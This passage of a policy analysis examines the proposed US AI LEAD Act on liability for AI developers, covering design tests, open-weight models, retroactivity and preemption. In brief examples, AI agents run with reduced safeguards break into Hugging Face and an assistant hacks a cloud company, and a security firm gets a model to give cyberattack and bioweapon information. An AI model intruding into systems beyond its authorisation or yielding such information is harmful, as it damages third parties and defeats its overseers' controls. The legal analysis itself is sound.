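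OpenAI was also running the agents, but the test for operators would be much harder to satisfy. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI knew the agents would recklessly cause damage, and OpenAI says its leaders did not grasp the significance of the earlier warnings.

The AI LEAD Act fits this case badly. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own use, which suggests that the sponsors wanted it to cover internal systems. But the alternative-design test depends on what the developer could have done "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the intrusion. A claimant could try to avoid the test by arguing that it was manifestly unreasonable to run the model with reduced safeguards in a flawed environment. The bill would be better if the test referred to the time when the developer first used,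 sold or distributed the system.

The bill works better when the agent is already on the market. In the Singapore working group's example, Alice's assistant hacked a cloud company. The company's customers would have a claim against the assistant's developer for their financial losses if they could show that careless design made the break-in possible. The company might not have a claim, because the bill gives the right to sue to individuals.

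### Innovation and competition with China

At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to "continue to be competitive with AI", according to Roll Call. Hawley replied in effect that AI agents are products, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

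In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin told AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that innovation and safety are compatible and that companies have preferred to get their products to market quickly.

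Neither reply covers costs in much detail, but there is a better one for the claims that require carelessness. A developer can defeat those claims by taking every precaution worth its cost, so the claims should not stop a project that does more good than harm. The objection is stronger against the strict claim. If judges read that claim broadly, a careful developer might withdraw even a useful product, such as the medical chatbot that would lose money under strict liability. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the alternative-design test to both claims.

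Chinese companies would face the same liability for anything they offer in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to appoint an American resident to receive legal papers before offering a system there. This would be hard to enforce against a company that publishes its model's weights and has no American assets. An American business that used the model might then be liable in the developer's place, which would make foreign models less attractive.

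### Developers that publish their weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from removing the safeguards. 葉 notes that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

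The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's "substantial modification", provided the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. It is well known in the field that people strip safeguards from published models, so a developer would struggle to call this unexpected. There would be a stronger case for excusing the developer if a hospital retrained a chatbot to control surgical equipment. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model product liability bill would similarly keep the developer responsible unless someone alters the AI model "substantially and unforeseeably".

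This is a sensible rule for a company that releases a model with advanced hacking skills. It is harsh for a student who publishes a small model for free, because the AI LEAD Act has no exemption like the EU's for non-commercial open-source software. Most such models are not very dangerous, and carelessness would be difficult to prove, but even a weak lawsuit can ruin someone who earns nothing from the model. Exempting non-commercial models below a certain level of ability would remove most of the problem without protecting the companies that create the largest risks.

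If no safeguard survives publication, the Hawley–Murphy bill leaves courts with the harder question of whether a developer acts unreasonably by publishing any model it knows can hack. The test would be meaningless if courts accepted any safeguard as sufficient, but accepting none would in effect ban the publication of such models. Congress ought to make that choice rather than leave it to the first jury that hears such a case.

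### Injuries before the law

The AI LEAD Act would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not begin until they turned 18. Someone who discovered an injury at 13 in 2024 could sue until 2033.

Developers can fairly object that new liability cannot change how careful they were in the past. The objection has less force where they were negligent, because the law already required them to take care and the new claim mostly makes an old wrong easier to prove. It has more force for losses that nobody could previously claim for, such as a stranger's purely financial loss, and for harm that happened despite all possible care.

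The Constitution permits some retroactive civil liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that made coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease, including those who had left the industry before the statute passed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down a law that charged a company for the health care of miners it had stopped employing decades earlier. AI companies' recent conduct looks closer to the first case. One compromise would apply the carelessness claims to past injuries and the strict liability claim only to future ones.

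### Federal claims on top of state ones

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that a federal moratorium on state AI rules would remove the accountability that is starting to emerge and put nothing in its place.

The AI LEAD Act would give Frazier little of the uniformity he wants. Although the U.S. Senate bill's findings include a promise of "more predictable legal outcomes," the bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. A developer would therefore face a new federal claim in addition to existing state claims. Courts normally prevent a victim from collecting twice for the same loss, but the developer might still have to defend both cases.

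A federal minimum is more valuable to victims than uniformity. The minimum would give a person in a state that does not treat software as a product much the same basic claim as someone in California. A state could not take that claim away by enacting a liability shield like the one Illinois considered.
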